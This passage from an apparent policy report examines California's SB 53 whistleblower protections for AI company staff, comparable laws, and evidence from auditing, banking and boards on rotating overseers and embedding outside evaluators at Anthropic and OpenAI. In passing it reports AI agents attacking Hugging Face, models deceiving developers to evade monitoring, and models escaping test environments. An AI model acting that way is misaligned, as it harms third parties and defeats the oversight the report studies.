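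The California Legislature gave the widest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents are:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampering with them, that causes injury, death or property damage
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes injury or death
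- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

It is unclear how many people this covers, and a court may have to decide. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover much of the staff, while a narrow one might cover only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks.

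A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

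The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so she keeps her protection even if she is wrong. But the law protects only reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem.

She may also report that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, even if she doesn't expect any deaths to result. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, so an accountant or a recruiter who learned that the company had broken its own framework could also report it under that law.

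SB 53 lets the state enforce some of the red lines that companies set for themselves, whereas no outside body could ever enforce Anthropic's promise to pause. If a large developer commits in its framework not to release a model that fails a certain test, releasing one breaks the law, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The company can still rewrite its framework, though LawAI notes that it must publish a justification for any material change.

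The law also forbids companies to make or enforce contracts that prevent a covered employee from making these reports. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights through a permanent workplace notice or in writing once a year. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

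According to the National Law Review, an employee can sue over retaliation herself, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce the transparency rules. She must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

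### The same evidence in different hands

Suppose a tester at a large AI company in San Francisco checks whether a new model can help people make biological weapons. The company's filters fail on 30 of her 200 hardest questions, and two biologists tell her the answers could help a novice grow something capable of killing thousands. The launch is nine days away, and her manager says the company can improve the filters after launch. She sends her results to the Attorney General. Three weeks later, the company fires her for "poor collaboration".

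SB 53 protects her because assessing this risk is her job, the danger involves a biological weapon and far more than 50 people, and she has good reason to believe the danger is real. The company might defend the dismissal with a series of bad performance reviews from the previous year, which could be enough, but a single bad review written a week after her report probably would not be. During the case, she could ask a judge for a temporary order against the retaliation, and the company could not suspend that order by appealing.

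A contractor who ran the same tests and sent the same email would have no claim under SB 53 if the company ended his contract, because he isn't an employee. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat him as an employee, but he would have to risk his job before finding out.

If the tester hears nothing from the Attorney General for a month and gives her results to a journalist, SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect that disclosure, even if the danger is imminent. Her earlier report remains protected, but the company can now say it dismissed her for leaking confidential information, which is much easier to prove than poor collaboration.

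The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a harder case. If one of the OpenAI responders who noticed suspicious activity in June had called the Attorney General, she would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and a few odd log entries might not have given her that cause. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether an employee who had foreseen the attack and warned a government body would have been protected.

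### Criticisms and the case for the law

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers too. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed these groups and narrowed what people could report. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details. The legislature disclosed letters in which opponents objected to the early protections, but not its direct communications with Wiener's office, so it isn't clear who asked for the changes.

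Legislators also removed protection for outside organisations that test models. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch call this a serious loss because these testers don't have the same conflicting incentives as employees. If a company ignores their findings, a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from telling a regulator. Ganz and Koch also think the law puts too much responsibility on individuals. A company must publish an assessment of each model's catastrophic risk, but it need not update that assessment or act on a new danger before someone gets hurt, so until then the public depends on an employee willing to risk her career.

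Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the 50-person threshold is arbitrary and very hard to prove, and expects companies to exploit every qualification in court. An engineer may know that a model sometimes escapes its test environment but not how many people it could hurt. The threshold also excludes smaller disasters. An engineer who expected 40 deaths could report only a breach of the law, and only if she could find one.

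Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a danger that has not yet hurt anybody. Luskin and the San Francisco Public Press both suggest that most harms must happen before an employee can report them, but they seem to have confused two definitions. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, though the definition of that term mainly determines which jobs make someone a covered employee.

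The penalties are weak. LawAI reports that the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.8 billion, or roughly $10,000 every five seconds. A lawsuit could cost a company far more, though how much more is uncertain. LawAI says a successful whistleblower would be entitled to damages, but Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and for letting companies send disputes to private arbitration. The law also doesn't mention lost shares, which may be worth more to an AI researcher than several years' salary.

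Wiener's main argument for the law is that it protects people who report unsafe practices even when those practices are legal. He called this protection new. It was new for AI companies, but the San Francisco Public Press found that American laws for aviation, cars and railways already provided it, and covered contractors as well. For at least some staff at AI companies, the law addressed the central complaint of the 2024 letter.

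Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording. He said that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets. This argument is more reasonable for limiting who may receive a report than for limiting who may make one. A contractor who writes to the Attorney General hasn't told a competitor anything, and SB 53 already exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

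The law may also help by building AI expertise in the state government, since someone in the Attorney General's office has to be able to tell whether a report about a model's behavior is alarming or mistaken. Ganz and Koch report that the office announced it was hiring an AI expert, and they hope that well-informed officials will eventually require companies to report the dangers themselves.

### The first year

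Nobody is publicly known to have won or lost a retaliation case under SB 53's provisions, which took effect in January 2026. The number of reports is also unknown, but the Attorney General must publish anonymised figures every year, starting in January 2027. A low number would be hard to interpret because it could mean that companies behaved well, that employees were afraid to report, or that most employees didn't know whether the law covered them.

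Three dismissals show where the law might and might not have helped. Devin Kim, one of xAI's first engineers, sued the company in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he says that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. xAI did not immediately comment. SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim was fired, so he sued under other California law. His complaint says that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That wording suggests that lawyers have to work hard to present a warning about danger as a report of illegality.

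In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed its plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger would probably not apply, because her concerns were about child safety.

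The law came closest to being tested in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (The Straits Times, 2026) connects the accusation to their work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI, and adds that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety.

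The three probably counted as covered employees, but SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators or social media readers among the people they could safely tell. One of them had also talked to board members and executives, and the law might protect those conversations if they concerned a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The three would then have to show that their internal statements contributed to the dismissals, and OpenAI would answer that it objected only to the sharing of information. A researcher who raises the same concern through several channels can therefore be fired for using one that the law doesn't cover.

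Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California has tried to change that. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

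In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed reports about the incident (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The claims Boone describes concern public nuisance and deception, not retaliation. But if Bonta is right that the company has withheld incidents from him, he needs an employee who knows about them and feels safe enough to tell him.

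Outsiders can detect some breaches without a whistleblower, such as a company's failure to publish a document. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). But it usually takes an insider to know that a published document is false.

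California is still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats basic questions as open, such as which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. One of its writers now works for the state office that receives companies' incident reports. Another is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former trustee who joined Anthropic's management. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

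SB 53's whistleblower provisions are untested. They may have stopped a manager from punishing someone, or persuaded an employee to speak, but there is no public evidence of either.

### Other states, Europe and Congress

| Law | Contractors | Dangers that break no law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered employees only, above the catastrophic threshold | In force since January 2026 |
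| New York's general whistleblower law | Covered | Covered if "substantial and specific" | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covered | Covered only where EU law requires the company to act | In force; its extension to the EU's AI Act was due in August 2026 |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Covered | Covered if "substantial and specific" | Not passed by August 2026 |

New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. To protect whistleblowers, New York relies on its existing labor law, which doesn't require a foreseeable risk of 50 casualties. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. Illinois widened its general whistleblower law in 2025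 to cover employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith. These protections are better than California's in important respects, but most staff of the leading American AI companies work in California.

Unlike SB 53, the EU directive protects people who go to the press if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. It also protects relatives whom an employer might punish, which LawAI thinks would matter in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI. The EU's AI Office has opened its own reporting channel, and Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if they can't find an expert to report to at home. However, they could not count on European employment law to protect them if their employers found out.

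Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass in some form. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, has its own version of these protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into arbitration.

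A federal law could strengthen whistleblower protection or weaken it. Federal law can override SB 53, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. If Congress blocked state laws without replacing their whistleblower provisions, covered employees would lose the right to report dangers that don't involve illegal conduct.

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its staff also gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Luskin notes that the Act covers reports to members of Congress and that its remedies include back pay with interest. An Anthropic employee could use it if the company misled investors about the safety of its models, but not to report a danger the company had honestly disclosed.

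### Reporting inside the company

After the 2024 scandal over its exit agreements, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reports that Anthropic also dropped such clauses from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raise safety concerns. OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy explains how to report a problem and forbids retaliation. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI later updated its whistleblower policy after Anthropic took similar steps, following complaints that AI start-ups were ignoring rules that apply to every company.

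These policies help if a manager has misunderstood a problem or never heard of it. They are less useful if the report is about a decision that senior executives have already made. LawAI warns that SB 53 doesn't say who should run the internal channel. Company lawyers running it would owe their loyalty to the company, and an executive running it might be the subject of the report.

Anonymity is also fragile. If 12 people have seen a certain test result and an anonymous report quotes it, the company has 12 suspects. It may be able to narrow the list using the writing style or records of who opened the file, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying. An employee could protect herself by describing the danger in general terms, but that would make the report less persuasive.

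The deadlines are slow for this industry, because a company could take up to three months to tell its directors about a report and might release the model in the meantime. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so an employee worried about next week's launch would do better to contact one of its members directly. But it is doubtful that SB 53 would protect her for doing so, because the committee belongs to the foundation rather than the company and may not count as having authority over her.

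There is little evidence on whether AI staff trust these arrangements. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at frontier companies by AIWI, a whistleblower charity that Koch founded. Every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered, and people who answer a whistleblower charity's survey are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The question was also about trust in government, so it doesn't show whether staff know how to use their own company's channels.

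Companies could check whether covered employees know which reports are protected by asking each of them once a year whom they would contact about a dangerous launch. They could then publish the share who named a contact covered by the law's protections. Companies that give notice by letter would need to add only one question, because SB 53 already requires them to get an acknowledgement from every covered employee.

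### How whistleblowers fare

There have been too few AI whistleblowers to study statistically, but many people have reported corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credited employees with exposing about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Employees have no official duty to look for fraud, but they often see it.

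In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. This figure rests on a small number of people and on their own accounts, some of which come from lawsuits. It is probably higher than the true rate of punishment, because people who suffer retaliation are more likely to sue and so become known by name, while someone whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem may never appear in the data. But an employee deciding whether to speak up will mostly have heard of the public cases.

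Cases in the technology industry are also discouraging. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired from its AI ethics team after she protested a colleague's dismissal, told the US Senate that for a whistleblower "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". She had feared she would never work in technology again. The San Francisco Public Press found that well-known AI whistleblowers continued their careers, but that former Meta employees who exposed the company faced years of unemployment.

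The experience of AI whistleblowers so far may be a poor guide for later ones. Several of the best known, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Jacob Coxon, spoke publicly after resigning, so they had no job to protect. Researchers with rare skills and years of high pay can also find new work more easily than a hospital clerk who reports false bills. However, there are only a few leading AI companies, and all of them might refuse to hire an engineer known for reporting her employer.

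### Protection without reward

SB 53 gives whistleblowers some protection from retaliation but no reward. Some other American laws pay them. Under the False Claims Act, for example, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and such rewards are common, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

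The SEC also pays whistleblowers under the Dodd-Frank Act, and made its first award in 2012. They receive 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million, and one person received $279 million in 2023. Tips rose from about 3,000 in the 2012 financial year to about 18,000 in 2023, though some of that growth must reflect publicity, and many tips lead nowhere. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the federal programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at the companies it newly affected. They compared these with companies whose employees could already earn rewards under state laws. Dodd-Frank also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the study can't isolate the effect of the money.

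Money may matter less to people with strong moral motives. For *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 American employees how they would respond to misconduct under different legal rules. When people found the misconduct deeply wrong, rewards were often unnecessary and could even discourage them from reporting it. When they cared less, a large reward helped, but a small one could be worse than none. The questions were hypothetical, and people may be braver in a survey than at work. But the results suggest that employees who joined an AI company to make it safer mainly need to know that speaking up won't ruin them.

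SB 53's fines are too small to fund a large reward. Suppose an AI researcher has $3 million of unvested shares and expects a 40% chance of being fired and losing them if she reports a danger. Without legal protection, her expected loss is 40% × $3 million = $1.2 million. If she had a 50% chance of winning a retaliation case and recovering everything, the law would reduce this to $600,000. A reward of 30% of a $1 million fine would be $300,000. If one report in four led to a fine, the reward would be worth $75,000 to her on average, and she would still expect to lose $525,000.

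Better protection would do more for her than that reward. If clearer rules raised her chance of winning to 80%, her expected loss would fall to $240,000 without any reward. But if the court could restore her salary and not her shares, her expected loss would stay at $1.2 million however strong her case was. California could fix this by stating that a company that unlawfully dismisses a whistleblower must let her shares vest as if she had stayed.

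Whistleblower protections don't help when an employee has come to share her company's view of the risks, because she no longer sees a danger to report to the Attorney General. They are most useful to colleagues who still disagree with the company.

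## Term limits, rotation and resident examiners: evidence from auditing, banking and boards

A term limit is meant to work earlier than a whistleblower law, by rotating people out before familiarity changes how they see the risks. Auditors, bank supervisors and company directors have worked under versions of this rule for decades, and economists have measured some of the effects. AI companies have barely tried it. But since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where the evaluators may grow close to the people they are checking.

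### Three designs

Someone on a short renewable term serves for a year or two and can then seek another term. This makes it easy to replace a person who does the job badly, but it gives power to whoever decides on renewal.

A long non-renewable term prevents anyone from using reappointment to reward or punish the holder. The US Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, serves a single 15-year term. The European Court of Human Rights adopted non-renewable terms in 2010. Its judges had served renewable six-year terms, which left them dependent on their home governments for renomination, and they now serve a single nine-year term. The drawback is that nine or 15 years gives holders plenty of time to form friendships that could compromise their independence.

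Forced rotation moves people to other work and lets them keep their careers. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand it over after five years and stay away for five more. The partner's firm can keep the client indefinitely.

Some invented numbers show why renewal matters. Suppose an overseer values her seat at $100,000 a year, counting pay, status and interest, and expects to keep it for nine years. In her first year she thinks about opposing the chief executive, which would add 20 percentage points to her chance of losing the seat at the next renewal. Under one-year terms, eight further years are at stake:

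expected cost of opposing him = 20% × 8 × $100,000 = $160,000

An overseer with a single nine-year term does not risk her position by displeasing the people she oversees, provided that nobody can remove her early. A short term makes her less independent if those people can influence whether it is renewed.

Anthropic announced no cap on how many one-year terms its trustees could serve. Management has no vote on renewal, which is much better than letting the chief executive decide. But a trustee who keeps quarrelling with management needs the votes every year of colleagues who may be tired of the quarrel. Non-renewable five-year terms, with one of the five seats opening each year, would remove that pressure, though they would not solve the Trust's problem with empty seats.

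Term limits are untested as a safeguard against co-optation in AI development. No AI company or government AI safety institute is publicly known to have a true term limit for the people who judge whether AI models are safe. The nearest example is Meta's Oversight Board, whose members can serve at most three three-year terms. The board reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, but has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model.

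### Changing the auditor

It is hard to measure whether rotation improves audits, because outsiders normally see only the finished accounts and cannot tell whether the auditor made the company correct its profits. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese data that recorded companies' figures before and after the audit, so they could see when the auditor had insisted on a change.

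China also makes partners rotate after five years. Lennox and colleagues found that auditors made adjustments significantly more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Supporters of rotation would predict the first-year result, since a newcomer notices things her predecessor had stopped questioning. The last-year result is more interesting because partners became stricter when they had had the most time to get close to the client. The most likely reason is that they knew a colleague was about to read their files.

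Rotation seems to work partly because people expect their work to be checked. An AI company could get some of this benefit without permanently moving anyone, by having a second team repeat a sample of each evaluator's work every year and telling the evaluators in advance.

American evidence is less encouraging. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used several years of data from the US audit regulator on a large cross-section of listed companies. On average, it found no sign that audits got worse over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that they improved when a new partner took over. Rotation did create extra work, as audit hours were higher at the start of a partner's tenure and then fell, while fees rose over the tenure.

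These two studies disagree less than they seem to. The Chinese study measured the corrections themselves, whereas the American study had to rely on less direct signs of quality, which may miss small improvements. Audit firms in the United States also plan handovers years ahead to limit disruption. Because every American partner has to leave a client after five years, the American data can't show what happens when one stays for 15, and the cap itself may be preventing the decline that Gipper and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

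In both countries, the client kept paying the same audit firm. A new partner has no old friendships with the client but has the same financial incentive to keep it happy, so we can't learn from these studies what rotation would do without that incentive.

### Changing the bank supervisor

State-chartered American banks have two supervisors, one state and one federal, and the law requires them to take turns leading examinations at many of these banks. Both supervisors apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (strong) to 5 (close to failure). Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) treated this rotation as a natural experiment. Neither the bank nor the supervisor chooses whose turn it is, so a rating change that follows the rotation schedule is probably due to the change of supervisor.

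*Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly reversed the downgrades by raising ratings more often. While federal supervisors were in charge, banks reported worse assets and lower profits, and held more capital against losses. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

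Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal bank examiners. Writers on term limits sometimes cite their study, but it did not test the effect of time in post. A federal examiner who had known a bank for ten years could still be tougher than a state examiner who had just arrived. The researchers found that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

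### Long-serving directors and the cost of replacing them

The best evidence on how length of service affects oversight comes from company boards. In *Zombie Board*, Huang and Hilary (2018) compared American companies by how long their directors had served. Company value and profitability rose with average tenure until roughly nine or ten years, then fell. Decisions on takeovers, financial reporting and the chief executive's pay showed the same pattern. Huang and Hilary interpret this as directors spending years learning the business, until their habit of agreeing with management outweighs what they have learned.

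A comparison like this could mislead, because struggling companies may lose directors sooner and complacent ones may keep them longer. So Huang and Hilary also looked at companies where an outside director had died suddenly. The share price tended to rise on the news if the death moved the board's average tenure towards the best level, and to fall if it moved tenure away. Sudden deaths are rare, and share prices reflect what investors expect, which is a poor guide to whether anyone is protecting the public. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain unless tenure matters.

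Removing directors on a timetable can also backfire, because someone has to choose the replacements. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of each board that had joined after the chief executive took office. Where this share was larger, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results, and their pay was higher but no more closely tied to performance. If the chief executive stays, a strict term limit raises the share automatically, because the directors who were there first are the first to leave. This is an argument for limiting the chief executive's tenure too, which nobody at a leading AI company has proposed. At Anthropic, term limits for trustees couldn't raise the share, because Dario Amodei has run the company from the start and every trustee joined during his tenure.

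Rotation also loses expertise, including early suspicions that examiners never wrote down. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later reported that supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had noticed risks in the responsible unit years earlier and planned to look into them, but never did. One reason was that the New York Fed had reorganised its supervision teams in 2011, and the people who knew about the unit had moved on.

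A new evaluator also has to ask the people she is checking how everything works, while one who has been there for two years knows which of their answers to doubt. When SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in 2026, it received 110 pages of extra material and put more than 70 further questions to the company over two months (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report on Anthropic's evaluators). Only the company's own staff could answer those questions.

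### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun this work. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervisors' practice of stationing resident examiners at the largest banks.

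METR's six people have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. 春夏冬 reports that the exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic withholds the building details because evaluators also work with its competitors and might leak something by accident. It has encouraged its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Other METR employees are not allowed to see the team's work.

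Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as confidential intellectual property. Anthropic makes the final decision about what falls into those categories. METR can then say publicly what access it had.

METR had already shown some independence under worse terms. On 20 October it published a review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had kept a veto over the review and an unlimited right to cut it, but used neither. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Unpublished examples of worrying behaviour also led METR to judge that two kinds of risk were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than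 the public version suggested.

For its next report, METR spent August to October studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed staff about 15 times and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could cut any non-public information from this report, a wider power than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only agreed categories.

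Members of the British parliament then asked to see the rest. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December (White, 2026), saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White acknowledged that the cuts make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic may be right about the danger, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would be harmful. METR was free to publish its conclusions, which were unflattering to a company that says it wants to slow the frontier, but not all the evidence behind them.

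### Assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed all four choices but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the lab's access as not comparable to an employee's.

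| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, no announced end date | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| What the company can cut | Information in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
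| Other limits on publication | None announced | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The limits on publication and conversations matter most. Many OpenAI employees worry most about powerful models that the company never releases, and Transluce can examine at least one such model but can't publish its findings. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to warn Apollo without her manager knowing would probably not call. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages.

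OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has also agreed that Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes about access there. Anthropic has not announced a similar arrangement. This gives the committee information from people who don't work for OpenAI, which it badly lacked during the Hugging Face attack. But Altman promised employee-like access, and so far OpenAI has nominally kept that promise while providing less access than it implied.

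### Money, jobs and time limits for evaluators

The evaluators' own rules on money are fairly strict. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. Apollo Research does ask clients to pay the market price, as auditors do, but it refuses work whose pay depends on the result and excludes any employee with a financial interest in the company under review (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, and by that standard METR's free computing is at least a small problem.

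Rules about later jobs are much less extensive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Anthropic has announced no ban on hiring its evaluators, and one of its former trustees already works for its management. American law, by comparison, bars a senior bank examiner from taking a job at the bank for a year after leaving the regulator. Goodfire could face a larger temptation than any individual assessor, because an AI company can buy it outright. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which turned the idea down.

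No public rule limits how long an individual may stay on one of these teams. The OpenAI pilots end too soon for this to matter, but METR's place at Anthropic could last for years.

A term limit would also miss friendships that began before the term. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly for this reason. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to withdraw. The comparison is fair, but hardly anybody outside this social circle has the skill to do the work. METR lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, so a team of six is equal to more than a fifth of them. Rotating that team every two years would soon use up everyone qualified, and moving people between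 Anthropic and OpenAI would raise legal concerns at both companies. For now, it seems better to require evaluators to publish their ties and to exclude those with the closest ties.

### Resident examiners at the New York Fed

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is less reassuring than the company may have intended. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners working inside the largest American banks for years before the crash of 2008, and they failed to prevent it. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors, and supervisors who deferred to the banks and depended on them for information. The long process of reaching consensus weakened any criticism. One employee told Beim's team that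 they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

If that is typical, no workable term limit is short enough. METR's study of Anthropic's research lasted 11 weeks.

Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up, and Carmen Segarra seemed to be one, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed in late 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs from inside. *Inside the New York Fed* (Bernstein, 2014), published by the news organisation ProPublica, tells her story. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and, she says, pressed her to change her finding. They dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. By then she had secretly recorded some 46 hours of meetings. In one recording, the Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", but his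 team then raised it with Goldman only gently.

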